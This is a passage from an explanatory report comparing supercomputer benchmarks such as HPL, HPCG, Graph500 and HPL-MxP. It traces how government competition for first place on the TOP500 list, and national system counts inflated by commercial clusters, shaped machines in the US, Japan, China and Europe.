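Dongarra and Heroux expected the gap between HPL and real programs to grow, and feared that the quickest route to an exaflop/s on HPL would be "very unattractive" for their own applications. They were partly right. The exascale machines with HPCG scores run HPCG at between 0.55% and 1.04% of their HPL speed, against 3.6% for Fugaku. But LineShine and El Capitan are also the fastest machines on HPCG, so the exascale race did produce better computers for sparse problems, though their HPCG speeds did not rise in proportion to their HPL scores.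 HPCG is an extreme case because it contains almost no dense arithmetic. A program with a fair amount of dense arithmetic will run at a higher share of peak than the HPCG score implies.

### Graphs and electricity

Graph500 uses almost no floating-point arithmetic. A graph is a set of points joined by links, such as people and their friendships. The main test, breadth-first search, starts at one point, finds every point linked to it, then every point linked to those, and so on until it has reached all the points it can. The score is the number of links followed per second. The computer spends most of its time fetching data from unpredictable places in memory and across the network.

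Fugaku followed about 204 trillion links per second when it won this ranking for the eleventh time in a row, according to *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* by RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs the machine. By November 2025 it had dropped to second. In an earlier edition, which Fugaku won, a commercial cluster of H100s in Dallas came second with 127 trillion links per second. The cluster used 512 nodes to Fugaku's 152,064, but Fugaku searched a graph with eight times as many points.

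The Graph500 ranking is a poor basis for national totals because few owners of large machines keep it up to date. In that edition, 22 of the first 88 entries were IBM BlueGene/Q machines from 2012, and El Capitan was not among the 88.

The Green500 reuses HPL results from the TOP500 and ranks machines by HPL speed divided by electrical power. It can have at most 500 entries, and has fewer when owners don't report power figures. The leader in June 2026 was KAIROS, a French machine with 73.3 gigaflop/s per watt. It reached only 3.05 petaflop/s on HPL, which put it close to the bottom of the TOP500. TOP500 notes that when several machines use identical technology, the smaller ones consistently score slightly higher on efficiency.

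The comparison is more useful among the largest machines. LineShine achieves 52.1 gigaflop/s per watt and El Capitan 60.9. LineShine is 22% faster on HPL but draws about 42% more power, 42.2 megawatts against roughly 29.7.

### Speed at lower precision

HPL-MxP factorises the matrix in low precision and then refines the solution (Dongarra and Luszczek, *HPL-MxP benchmark*, 2026), a shortcut that HPL forbids.

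A simple division shows how refinement works. Someone who can only work to two digits might calculate 1 ÷ 3 as 0.33. Multiplying back gives 0.99, so the error is 0.01. Dividing that by 3, again to two digits, gives 0.0033, and adding it to the first answer gives 0.3333, which is correct to four digits. HPL-MxP does the same with millions of equations. It measures the error in high precision, then estimates a correction using the low-precision factors and GMRES, a method that, like conjugate gradient, improves an approximate solution step by step. It repeats this until the solution is as accurate as a 64-bit one. Nearly all the arithmetic is in the factorisation, so a machine with fast low-precision circuits finishes much sooner. The score is based on about the same number of operations as in HPL, so the shorter time raises it.

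The table compares the three machines, with speeds in petaflop/s.

| | LineShine | El Capitan | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL | 2,198 | 1,809 | 442 |
| HPCG | 22.0 | 17.4 | 16.0 |
| HPCG as a share of HPL | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| HPL-MxP | 7,920 | 16,700 | at most 3,300 |
| HPL-MxP divided by HPL | 3.6 | 9.2 | at most 7.5 |

Most of these figures are from June 2026. A Russian trade report, Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), gives the same leading scores for November. Fugaku's last two figures are upper limits. It ranked eighth on HPL-MxP in November 2025, according to RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025). CHIE-4 ranked fifth on the same list, with a score of 3,300.

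LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan on HPL but less than half as fast on HPL-MxP. It runs only 3.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL, which TOP500 attributes to its use of general-purpose processors alone, without dedicated low-precision accelerators. Such processors typically double in speed each time the number of bits halves, so going from 64 bits to 16 would make the arithmetic four times as fast, close to LineShine's gain. El Capitan's accelerators have special circuits for multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers, and their speed rises much more steeply as precision falls.

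A high multiple can also be a sign of weak 64-bit arithmetic. CHIE-4 has the highest multiple, 24.4, because its B200 chips are 56 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at 64-bit. The multiple is less than half that ratio partly because moving data takes up more of the time when the arithmetic is so fast. LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on HPL but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP, so a country with several machines like CHIE-4 would look far weaker on the TOP500 than it is in low-precision arithmetic.

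HPL-MxP solves one huge system of equations and does not train a model. Tom's Hardware describes it as an approximation of the mathematics of AI training, which is fair with respect to matrix multiplication. MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses actual AI models. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a specified level of quality, and its inference tests measure how quickly a system answers requests with a trained model.

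Roughly twenty organisations take part in a round of MLPerf's training tests, mostly chip makers, server manufacturers and cloud companies. They decide how many chips to use, and a company that owns many thousands may submit results from only a few dozen. MLPerf is good for comparing chips and software, but adding up its results would be a poor way to estimate how much computing power a company or a country has.

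### Eagle and Fugaku

Microsoft's Eagle ranks seventh on the TOP500 and Fugaku ranks ninth, but their theoretical speeds at 8 bits differ by almost a factor of seven because their chips handle short numbers differently.

Each core of a Fugaku processor has two arithmetic units that work on 512 bits at a time. These bits can hold eight 64-bit numbers or sixty-four 8-bit ones, so the same unit does eight times as many operations per cycle at 8 bits. Fugaku's 158,976 processors have a combined peak of about 0.54 exaflop/s at 64 bits, which becomes roughly 4.3 exa-operations per second at 8. (The 8-bit operations are on whole numbers, because the processor has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.)

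An H100 has separate circuits for matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA designed mainly for short numbers. The area of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so the space of one 64-bit multiplier can hold many more than eight 8-bit multipliers. An H100 is about 30 times as fast at 8 bits as at 64. Eagle has about 14,400 of these chips, which together could reach 28.5 exaflop/s at 8 bits, or 6.6 times Fugaku's figure.

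One machine in the top ten is 8 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 64-bit, and another is 30 times as fast, so their HPL scores are a poor guide to how they would compare at training a model.

Fugaku is probably faster than Eagle for sparse simulations, although it ranks two places lower. Fugaku's processors can together read about 163 petabytes per second from memory, compared with about 48 for Eagle's accelerators. A program that spends its time waiting for data could therefore run more than three times as fast on Fugaku.

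## Why did governments compete to own the fastest supercomputer?

Governments funded all 22 machines that have led the TOP500, although manufacturers sometimes shared the development costs. Only three countries have held first place. In the 68 editions up to November 2026, American machines led 38 times, Japanese machines 17 times and Chinese machines 13 times.

Governments may have paid for the fastest supercomputers because they needed them for nuclear-weapons simulation, climate science and similar work, with first place on the TOP500 list as a by-product. Or they may have wanted first place itself, and chosen budgets and designs with the list in mind.

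The table gives each machine's score when it first took the lead, though several improved later. Most of the dates and scores come from TOP500's history of its leaders.

| First place | Machine | Country | HPL score | Sponsor or site | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 1993 | CM-5 | US | 59.7 gigaflop/s | Los Alamos | Nuclear weapons |
| Nov 1993, Nov 1994–Nov 1995 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | Japan | 124 gigaflop/s | National Aerospace Laboratory | Aircraft design |
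| Jun 1994 | Paragon XP/S 140 | US | 143 gigaflop/s | Sandia | Nuclear weapons |
| Jun 1996 | SR2201 | Japan | 232 gigaflop/s | University of Tokyo | University research |
| Nov 1996 | CP-PACS | Japan | 368 gigaflop/s | University of Tsukuba | Physics |
| Jun 1997–Jun 2000 | ASCI Red | US | 1.07 teraflop/s | Sandia | Nuclear weapons |
| Nov 2000–Nov 2001 | ASCI White | US | 4.94 teraflop/s | Livermore | Nuclear weapons |
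| Jun 2002–Jun 2004 | Earth Simulator | Japan | 35.9 teraflop/s | Earth Simulator Center | Climate, earthquakes |
| Nov 2004–Nov 2007 | Blue Gene/L | US | 70.7 teraflop/s | Livermore | Nuclear weapons |
| Jun 2008–Jun 2009 | Roadrunner | US | 1.03 petaflop/s | Los Alamos | Nuclear weapons |
| Nov 2009–Jun 2010 | Jaguar | US | 1.76 petaflop/s | Oak Ridge | Open science |
| Nov 2010 | Tianhe-1A | China | 2.57 petaflop/s | Tianjin centre | Oil exploration, aircraft design |
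| Jun–Nov 2011 | K computer | Japan | 8.16 petaflop/s | RIKEN | General research |
| Jun 2012 | Sequoia | US | 16.3 petaflop/s | Livermore | Nuclear weapons |
| Nov 2012 | Titan | US | 17.6 petaflop/s | Oak Ridge | Open science |
| Jun 2013–Nov 2015 | Tianhe-2 | China | 33.9 petaflop/s | Guangzhou centre | Simulation, government security |
| Jun 2016–Nov 2017 | Sunway TaihuLight | China | 93.0 petaflop/s | Wuxi centre | Climate, manufacturing |
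| Jun 2018–Nov 2019 | Summit | US | 122 petaflop/s | Oak Ridge | Open science |
| Jun 2020–Nov 2021 | Fugaku | Japan | 416 petaflop/s | RIKEN | General research |
| Jun 2022–Jun 2024 | Frontier | US | 1.10 exaflop/s | Oak Ridge | Open science |
| Nov 2024–Nov 2025 | El Capitan | US | 1.74 exaflop/s | Livermore | Nuclear weapons |
| Jun 2026– | LineShine | China | 2.20 exaflop/s | Shenzhen centre | Shared public computing |

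(For the SR2201, the history has 232 gigaflop/s, but TOP500's November 1996 edition has 220.)

All twelve American machines that led the TOP500 belonged to Department of Energy laboratories. Eight of them, which led 26 of the 38 editions, were at Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, the three laboratories responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and the department then set up a programme called ASCI to replace the tests with simulations. Its planners estimated that simulating a whole weapon in three dimensions would take about 100 teraflop/s, and they wanted a machine that fast by 2004. The programme's ASCI Red machine reached just over 1 teraflop/s in 1997. The programme would probably have bought most of its machines even if nobody had published a ranking.

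At least one Japanese machine that topped the TOP500 was also built for a purpose that predated the list. Physicists at Tsukuba started planning CP-PACS in the summer of 1991, and the education ministry approved it in the spring of 1992, a year before the first TOP500.

### The Earth Simulator

Japan's government began the Earth Simulator project in 1997 to predict changes in the climate. The engineers aimed for a sustained speed of more than 5 teraflop/s on a program that simulates the atmosphere, rather than on LINPACK. The manufacturer, NEC, used 5,120 vector processors designed for this sort of work, while American centres were building their largest machines from commercial chips. According to CBS News' *Supercomputer Shatters Speed Mark*, the Japanese government spent $350 million to $400 million over five years.

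The machine opened in spring 2002 and ran the atmospheric program at 26.6 teraflop/s, more than five times the target. It reached 35.86 teraflop/s on LINPACK, almost five times the score of the previous leader, ASCI White. Route Fifty's *U.S. gains in supercomputing but loses top spot* (2002) reported that it was faster than the next 12 machines combined. No other new leader in the list's history has beaten its predecessor by so much.

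The target suggests that the designers cared more about climate science than rank, but Japanese officials saw the publicity value of having the fastest machine. In a slide from before the opening, titled *世界最速コンピュータによる地球変動予測の実現* ("Predicting global change with the world's fastest computer"), the government promised forecasts of El Niño a year ahead and hourly rainfall predictions on a 5-kilometre grid.

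American scientists compared the news to Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite that had shocked the United States into spending more on science. "In some sense we have a Computenik on our hands", Jack Dongarra told the New York Times in April 2002. The article also noted that the United States had concentrated on computers for weapons and neglected fields such as climate modelling.

The Energy Department's Office of Science, which pays for civilian research, used the Earth Simulator to argue for more money. In *Reasserting U.S. Leadership in Scientific Computation*, the department wrote that the country had already lost its lead in climate science, and that American researchers would work at a 10- to 100-fold disadvantage. It also said it understood the Japanese strategy very well "because we developed it". The office was seeking funds, so it had a reason to make the gap sound large, but the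 Japanese machine was useful. MIT Technology Review reported that within weeks, three of the six finalists for the Gordon Bell awards, which honour achievements in supercomputing, had run their projects on it.

In May 2004 the Department of Energy awarded $25 million to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The goal was "building the world's most powerful supercomputer by 2007", according to the laboratory's announcement, *Department of Energy Awards $25 Million to Oak Ridge National Lab* (2004). The laboratory's director planned to overtake the Earth Simulator within a year. Nextgov's *Oak Ridge gets super win* (2004) reported that officials expected the project to cost $150 million to $200 million over five years.

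Three weeks after the award, two members of Congress introduced a bill to support such machines. The House Committee on Science (2004), in its report on the *Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004*, began its case for the bill by noting that the fastest supercomputer was in Japan. The committee wanted researchers to have computers "among the most advanced in the world", which it explained as ranking among the top few both on tests such as LINPACK and on real scientific programs. The Act that Congress passed leaves out LINPACK and refers only to performance in solving scientific and engineering problems.

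The U.S. Congress (2004) authorised $50 million, $55 million and $60 million for fiscal years 2005, 2006 and 2007. These sums were modest compared with the $862.6 million that eleven federal agencies had spent on high-end computing research in 2003, which excluded some of the largest purchases. Congress also still had to appropriate the money, as CRA's *Supercomputing Authorization Heads to President* (2004) explained, and the House's energy spending bill contained only $30 million for a leading machine.

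The United States had already regained first place when President George W. Bush signed the Act on 30 November 2004. In September, one eighth of Livermore's Blue Gene/L, still at IBM's plant in Minnesota, had run LINPACK at 36.01 teraflop/s, 0.4% faster than the Earth Simulator. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that America had reclaimed the lead and that the machine would help keep the nuclear stockpile safe, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab's new BlueGene/L re-establishes U.S. dominance in supercomputers*. A larger part of Blue Gene/L then led the TOP500's *November 2004* (2004) edition as a "beta-System", before Livermore had a working machine.

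IBM and Livermore agreed to build Blue Gene/L in November 2001, months before Japan's Earth Simulator opened, so the project did not begin as a response to Japan, although Abraham's announcement makes it look like one. The weapons laboratories already had a plan and a budget. The Japanese machine probably had more effect on civilian science at Oak Ridge, which later housed four machines that ranked first on the TOP500 list. The first of them, Jaguar, reached the top in November 2009, more than two years after the original deadline.

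The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, was less alarmed that the top machine was in Japan. *Getting Up to Speed*, its 2005 report, called the Earth Simulator a "wake-up call", but the council believed the United States could have built an equally capable system with a similar investment. It worried more about whether anyone would still make the specialised processors, since two of the three Japanese companies in that business had already left it.

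### The K computer and second place

Blue Gene/L's success worried Japanese officials in turn. In September 2005, the science ministry, MEXT, set out a plan for a general-purpose computer with "the world's highest performance" in *「最先端・高性能汎用スーパーコンピュータの開発利用」プロジェクトの実現に向けて*. One page shows how countries' positions on the TOP500 had changed, and another compares the Earth Simulator with Blue Gene. The target was 10 petaflop/s, and the K computer later took its name from *kei*, the Japanese word for 10 quadrillion. Web Japan put the expected cost at ¥100 billion, then about $900 million.

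Reviewers of the plan soon asked whether concentrating money on one flagship would squeeze out other research. They also pointed out that other countries could easily overtake a machine whose main advantage was its size, and asked what else Japan would gain from the hardware. MEXT answered their questions in October 2005 in *最先端・高性能汎用スーパーコンピュータの開発利用* (2005).

The same doubts came up in public four years later, after a new government had promised to cut wasteful spending. On 13 November 2009, a panel in Tokyo examined the project's request for nearly ¥27 billion for the coming year. NEC and Hitachi had withdrawn that spring, leaving Fujitsu as the only manufacturer. The project's representatives argued, among other things, that becoming first in the world would give the public a dream. Renho, a member of the upper house, asked why Japan had to be first and whether second place would be enough.

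The panel recommended a cut that would almost have stopped the project. Nobel laureates held a meeting to protest. Ryoji Noyori, a chemist who was then president of RIKEN, the institute building the machine, argued that a country that bought its scientific computers abroad would become dependent on the seller. This was a better argument than the one about dreams, though it was a reason to build a computer in Japan, not necessarily the fastest one. The government restored most of the money.

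K took first place in June 2011 with 68,544 processors installed, and passed its target that November with 10.51 petaflop/s. Sequoia overtook it in June 2012, and RIKEN opened K to general users only that September. K was therefore still under construction or in testing for the whole year it led the list, although some scientists had early access. Most of the research on K came after it had lost first place, so a reasonable answer to Renho's question is that second place was good enough for the scientists.

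RIKEN's stated goal for K's successor, Fugaku, was instead to run some applications up to 100 times as fast as K within a limit on electrical power. Fugaku still took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2020, at 2.8 times the speed of the next machine. The New York Times article *Japanese Supercomputer Is Crowned World's Speediest* reported that researchers were already using it to study Covid-19.

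### Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2

China first led the TOP500 list in November 2010, with Tianhe-1A. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, designed it, but most of its speed came from American chips (14,336 Intel processors and 7,168 NVIDIA accelerators). The university's engineers connected the chips with a network they had developed, which carried data about twice as fast as the standard commercial product of the time. They also added 2,048 Chinese processors, which did little of the arithmetic.

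Tianhe-1A was 46% faster than Jaguar on LINPACK, but it reached only 55% of its theoretical peak, compared with about 75% for Jaguar. Connecting thousands of accelerators was still difficult, and the score is better evidence of China's ability to build large systems than of its ability to make chips.

American leaders reacted quickly. In November 2010 Energy Secretary Steven Chu listed the machine among Chinese advances in a speech about a new "Sputnik moment", though he thought the United States was still better at using supercomputers for research. President Barack Obama mentioned China's fastest computer in the State of the Union address two months later. But in a December 2010 report, Obama's council of science advisers warned that an arms race over FLOP/s could be very costly and draw money away from research into new kinds of computers.

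Tianhe-2 followed in June 2013, two years ahead of schedule. It had 16,000 nodes, each with two Intel processors and three Intel accelerators, and ran at 33.86 petaflop/s, nearly twice as fast as Titan. The university again supplied the network, along with the operating system and some processors for managing the machine. The university listed simulation, analysis and government security among the intended uses. Tianhe-2 led six editions of the TOP500 in a row. Because it depended on Intel chips, the US government was able to block an upgrade in 2015.

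On 29 July 2015 Obama signed an executive order that created the National Strategic Computing Initiative. The order told federal agencies to work together on several goals, the first of which was an exascale system about 100 times as fast as existing 10-petaflop/s machines on a range of applications. It did not mention the TOP500 or China, and it provided no money. Its timing suggests that China's Tianhe-2 helped win political support, but the Energy Department had been studying exascale computers since the late 2000s.

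The department seems to have timed its purchases to replace aging machines rather than to regain first place as soon as possible. In November 2014 it announced $325 million for Summit at Oak Ridge and Sierra at Livermore, with delivery about three years later, when the machines they replaced, Titan and Sequoia, would be getting old. China led ten editions of the list in a row, from June 2013 to November 2017. The US government could have bought a larger machine sooner if first place had been its main goal.

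### The exascale programmes

Chinese competition had a clearer effect on the American schedule in 2016, after Sunway TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China, became the world's fastest supercomputer. That September, experts from the Energy Department and the National Security Agency met to assess the machine, and they warned in their report that China could take the lead in high-performance computing as early as 2020. By the end of the year, the department had moved its target for the first exascale machine from 2023 to 2021.

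The US Department of Energy spent about $1.8 billion on the Exascale Computing Project, which developed software and applications and paid manufacturers for research. It bought the machines under separate contracts, worth more than $600 million for Frontier and about $600 million for El Capitan. Frontier was for open research in fields such as energy, medicine and materials. El Capitan was for work on the nuclear stockpile, including the many repeated simulations needed to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Frontier took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2022, a year after the revised target, and El Capitan did so in November 2024.

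The project judged its software by the scientific work it did, and required a group of its applications to run at least 50 times as fast as they had on the department's machines of about 20 petaflop/s. This target was hard to meet just by buying machines that could do more arithmetic, because many of the programs also depended on memory and the network. The target fits the view that the department wanted useful machines, even though competition with China had brought the date forward.

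The European Commission was more open about wanting a high rank. In April 2016 it proposed that Europe acquire two next-generation supercomputers, one of which would rank among the world's top three. It also gave the practical reason that European researchers and companies were increasingly processing their data outside the EU because they could not get enough computing time at home.

The eventual result was JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany. Its budget was about €500 million, including several years of operation. Half came from EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, and half from the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Researchers wanted it for detailed climate models and for training AI, among other uses. Germany's chancellor inaugurated it in September 2025. Two months later it ranked fourth on the TOP500 and was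 the first exascale machine on the list outside the United States. It gave Europe the computing capacity it wanted, though Europe had aimed for a higher rank.

### How the list influenced designs

The scores are some evidence that public targets influenced the size of machines. When they first reached one exaflop/s, JUPITER scored 1.000, Aurora 1.012 and Frontier 1.102. Earlier, ASCI Red had reached 1.068 teraflop/s and Roadrunner 1.026 petaflop/s. A climate model gains nothing special at exactly one exaflop/s, so computing needs alone would be unlikely to produce so many scores just above a round number. Agencies and manufacturers had agreed on these round numbers years earlier because they were easy to write into a plan and explain to a legislature. But reaching a round number is a different goal from ranking first, and JUPITER's owners reached theirs while three machines were still faster.

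It is harder to show that governments accepted a worse computer to get a better rank. William Kramer accused some centres of this without naming them. The closest thing to a test is to compare the top-ranked machines on HPCG, a benchmark of sparse matrix calculations that rewards fast memory and networks.

TaihuLight ran HPL almost nine times as fast as K, at 93.0 petaflop/s against 10.5, but K was faster on HPCG, at 0.60 petaflop/s against 0.48. K's HPCG speed was 5.7% of its HPL speed, and TaihuLight's was 0.5%. TaihuLight's designers gave it a great deal of arithmetic capacity and rather slow memory, as one would expect if they wanted a high rank. They may also have had little choice, since they were working with Chinese processors and a limited budget for memory. Ministry plans show that K's sponsors cared about rank too, yet K had an unusually balanced design.

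Even TaihuLight was useful to scientists who were willing to rewrite their programs for it. A Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize in 2016 with a simulation of the atmosphere that used more than ten million of the machine's processor cores.

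## What did the number of systems per country show?

When TaihuLight took first place in June 2016, China also passed the United States in the number of machines on the TOP500, by 168 to 165. A year earlier, China had 37. The two countries tied in November 2016, and the United States was ahead again in June 2017. Then China led for more than five years.

People draw three national statistics from the list: a country's number of systems, its share of the total Rmax, and the rank of its fastest machine. The number of systems, like Meuer's counts before 1993, ignores speed, although the fastest machine on the list is now about 770 times as fast as the slowest. The share of Rmax weights each machine by its speed, so it depends heavily on a few very fast machines. The rank of the fastest machine ignores the country's other machines.

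| | Nov 2017 | June 2018 | Nov 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems, United States | 143 | 124 | 118 |
| Systems, China | 202 | 206 | 227 |
| Share of Rmax, United States | 29.6% | 38.2% | 37.8% |
| Share of Rmax, China | 35.4% | 29.1% | 31.9% |
| Best machine, United States | 5th | 1st | 1st |
| Best machine, China | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

The 2017 counts are from Feldman (2017), in *China Pulls Ahead of U.S. in Latest TOP500 List*, and the shares for that edition from TelecomTV's *China knocks the US off the top spot in the global supercomputer*. The 2019 figures are from CDRinfo's copy of the official announcement. (Published figures vary a little. For November 2019, BestHub gives shares of 37.1% and 32.3%.)

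In November 2017, China led on all three measures. From June 2018, it had more machines, but the United States had more computing power.

China's lead in performance depended on one machine, TaihuLight. NRCPC, the organisation that built it, had 11.1% of the total Rmax in November 2017, nearly all of it from that computer. Without TaihuLight, China's share would have been about 24%, below the American 29.6%. Six months later the United States had 19 fewer systems on the list but a much larger share of the performance, because the new Summit and Sierra together supplied about 16% of the total. Without those two machines, the United States would still have been behind China.

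China's lead in the count depended on a large number of machines much further down the list.

### Clusters from three manufacturers

China's total rose from 37 systems in June 2015 to 109 in November. Universities and government laboratories plan their supercomputers years ahead, so their purchases alone are unlikely to explain the increase. Chinese suppliers built 88% of the 109 machines, though all but one ran on American processors.

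Most of the growth came from Lenovo, Inspur and Sugon. In November 2017 these three manufacturers had 81, 56 and 51 systems on the list, or 38% of all the entries. Inspur had had only 20 six months before. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2017), their shares of the total performance were 9.1%, 6.3% and 5.2%, which add up to 20.6%. The American manufacturer Cray had 19.5% with just 53 systems, so the average Cray was more than three times as fast as the average machine from the three Chinese companies. (Some of Lenovo's machines were in other countries, including a few large ones at European research centres.)

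Many of the new entries were rows of ordinary servers without accelerators. They were connected by Ethernet, the standard network in offices and data centres, whereas most scientific supercomputers use faster networks such as InfiniBand. About half of the systems on the 2018 and 2019 lists used Ethernet. The entries often described the owner only as an internet company, a telecom company or a cloud provider.

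A slow network reduces performance less on HPL than on most simulations, and Ethernet clusters typically reached about half of their theoretical peak on it. In 2017, a server with two good processors had a peak of about 1 teraflop/s. The 500th machine on that November's list ran at 548 teraflop/s, so roughly 1,000 such servers were enough for a place, and the largest internet companies owned hundreds of thousands of them.

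### One measurement, several entries

A manufacturer that sold the same configuration many times could run HPL on one cluster, sometimes before delivery, and submit the result for the others too. TOP500 sorts systems with the same Rmax by Rpeak, and sites with the same computer by memory size and then alphabetically. Lists from the 2010s contain consecutive entries with the same processor, network and Rmax to the last digit. Two separate HPL runs would hardly ever take exactly the same time, so most of these scores must be copies.

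A copied score is a reasonable estimate of speed, since identical hardware with the same settings should perform almost identically. But the founders had wanted to count only working machines, and a copied score is no evidence that the second cluster ever worked as a single computer.

American manufacturers had done the same thing earlier. In the 2000s, Hewlett-Packard and IBM had many entries for business servers at banks, telephone companies and retailers, often with identical scores and no named owner. The American total of 309 systems in November 2006 therefore also included many machines that did no science. Lenovo bought IBM's standard server business in 2014, which directly connects the two periods.

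Commercial clusters also gave some smaller countries surprisingly high counts. In November 2019 the Netherlands had 15 systems and Ireland 14, according to CDRinfo, while the United Kingdom had 11. A year earlier the Netherlands had only 6. Most of Ireland's systems were Lenovo clusters in commercial data centres. International companies favour both countries for data centres, so these counts are a poor measure of Irish or Dutch supercomputing.

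### Forty identical clusters

Suppose the 500 machines on a list have a total speed of 1,650 petaflop/s. Country C has 90 of them, totaling 500 petaflop/s, and country D has 120, totaling 600. A manufacturer in C then sells forty identical clusters to local internet companies. It measures one at 1.3 petaflop/s, just above the minimum speed for the list, and submits that score for all forty.

The list has a fixed length, so the forty slowest machines drop off. Suppose each ran at about 1.2 petaflop/s, and ten were in D and the rest in other countries.

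| | Systems in C | Petaflop/s in C | Systems in D | Petaflop/s in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 500 | 120 | 600 |
| After C adds forty clusters of 1.3 petaflop/s | 130 | 552 | 110 | 588 |
| If C had added one machine of 52 petaflop/s instead | 91 | 552 | 120 | 600 |

C's count rises by 44% and its total speed by 10%. C goes from 30 systems behind D to 20 ahead, partly because some of D's machines drop off the list even though they work as well as before. The total speed of the whole list rises by only 4 petaflop/s. Scientists would have found a single machine of 52 petaflop/s much more useful than forty separate clusters. It would have given C the same total speed but left it far behind D in the count. Of the 52 petaflop/s that C gained from the clusters, 50.7 come from a copied score.

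### Were these supercomputers?

The manufacturers could fairly argue that the clusters were real and could run the test, and that the TOP500's definition of a supercomputer does not depend on what a machine does when it isn't running the test. A bank's computers are also part of a country's computing power, so a national total should include them.

*Top500: Change or no change?*, from EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, proposes a stricter standard, under which LINPACK should run only on configurations that users can use. EPCC was thinking of supercomputers with several types of node, where the owner combines all of them for the benchmark but never lets a user run one job across them. The same standard would rule out a cloud cluster whose customers only rent a few servers at a time.

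Voluntary submission is a more serious problem for national comparisons. American internet companies such as Google and Amazon owned enormous numbers of servers in the 2010s and could have entered many clusters of this kind. They had little to gain, whereas a server manufacturer could advertise its share of the TOP500. China's lead of more than 100 systems in 2019 therefore partly reflected which companies wanted to be on the list. It is weak evidence about how many commercial clusters each country had, and even weaker evidence about scientific computing.

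### Separating research from business

As a remedy, Strohmaier proposed in 2021 to sample scientific computing and commercial data processing separately, arguing that they are very different markets. One sample would be the 100 fastest machines at research and academic sites, and the other the 100 fastest at industrial companies and computer manufacturers. He left out the categories "Government", "Classified" and "Others" for the time being. He tracked the speed of the slowest machine in each sample from 2009 to 2021.

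Limiting the research sample to 100 systems protects it from distortion by commercial clusters. In the invented example, all forty clusters would be candidates for the commercial sample, and any research machines they pushed off the full list would have been too slow for the research sample anyway. Strohmaier found that 100 worked reasonably well but larger samples were difficult. A larger research sample would presumably reach the part of the list where commercial clusters displace research machines.

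The categories only roughly match the distinction they are meant to capture. In the June 2026 data from Meuer and colleagues, Microsoft's Eagle is labelled "Industry", as are two machines of the Italian energy company Eni. Eagle is part of a cloud service, while Eni uses its computers largely to process seismic data and simulate oil and gas reservoirs, which is much closer to what a research centre does. Strohmaier acknowledged that industrial installations are hard to separate out. Two large clusters of NVIDIA H200 chips, belonging to the cloud companies Nebius and Core42, are labelled "Others". Strohmaier's method would leave them out of both samples, although they ranked 15th and 18th on the full list.

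Another approach is to count only the machines that are new in each edition, as in The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*. This better reflects what people are buying now than the full list, which includes machines that are many years old. In November 2025 there were 45 new systems, with a combined theoretical peak of 1.48 exaflop/s. But repeated entries can still distort the count. If forty identical clusters had entered the list together, they would all have counted as new and made up most of that edition's new systems. For national comparisons, Strohmaier's split is better.

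### The count in November 2026

The United States regained the lead in the number of systems in June 2023, by 150 to 134. By then China had largely stopped submitting new machines, and its old ones were dropping off the list as the performance needed to qualify rose. In June 2025, TOP500 reported that China had fallen from 63 systems to 46 in six months without adding any.

In November 2026 the United States had 163 systems on the TOP500 list and China had 18, which put China seventh, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Germany was second with 47 and Japan third with 46. The table shows the three countries with the most total performance and each one's share of the 19.57 exaflop/s that Открытые системы reports for the whole list.

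| | Systems | Total Rmax (petaflop/s) | Share of Rmax | Best machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 163 | 7,400 | 37.8% | 2nd |
| China | 18 | 2,357 | 12.0% | 1st |
| Japan | 46 | 1,584 | 8.1% | 9th |

In 2019 China ranked first by number of systems, second by total performance and third by its fastest machine. It now ranks seventh by number of systems, second by total performance and first by its fastest machine, LineShine. LineShine accounts for 93% of China's total performance, and the country's other 17 systems together have about 159 petaflop/s. That is less than half the performance of HANGANG, a new South Korean machine that entered the list in 12th place with 342.6 petaflop/s, according to ServerNews's *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

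The United States has 45 more systems than in November 2019, but its share of performance is the same to one decimal place. Italy has only 20 systems, but its three fastest supply 6.6% of the list's total speed, and the two that belong to Eni supply 5.4%. One oil company's purchases can therefore affect a country's share more than dozens of ordinary clusters.

China had 31 systems as recently as June 2026. Only 27 machines dropped off the list between June and November, and at least 14 of them were Chinese. One of the few new entries from China is again a telecom company's cluster. This time the owner is named, as China Telecom, and the machine uses Chinese chips, with processors from Hygon and accelerators from MetaX.

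## How did the United States restrict Chinese supercomputing centres?

In June 2019 the US government put Hygon, whose processors run China Telecom's new cluster, on its Entity List. Anyone supplying a listed organisation with goods covered by American export rules needs a licence. By April 2021 the list included seven Chinese supercomputing centres. Three had housed Tianhe-1A, Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight, and LineShine is now at a fourth, in Shenzhen.

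### How an Entity List designation works

A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides which organisations go on the Entity List. It must have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote, but changing or removing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep an organisation on the list.

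The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, publishes the decisions without warning. BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explains that an organisation with advance notice could stock up on goods, or set up aliases and new addresses.

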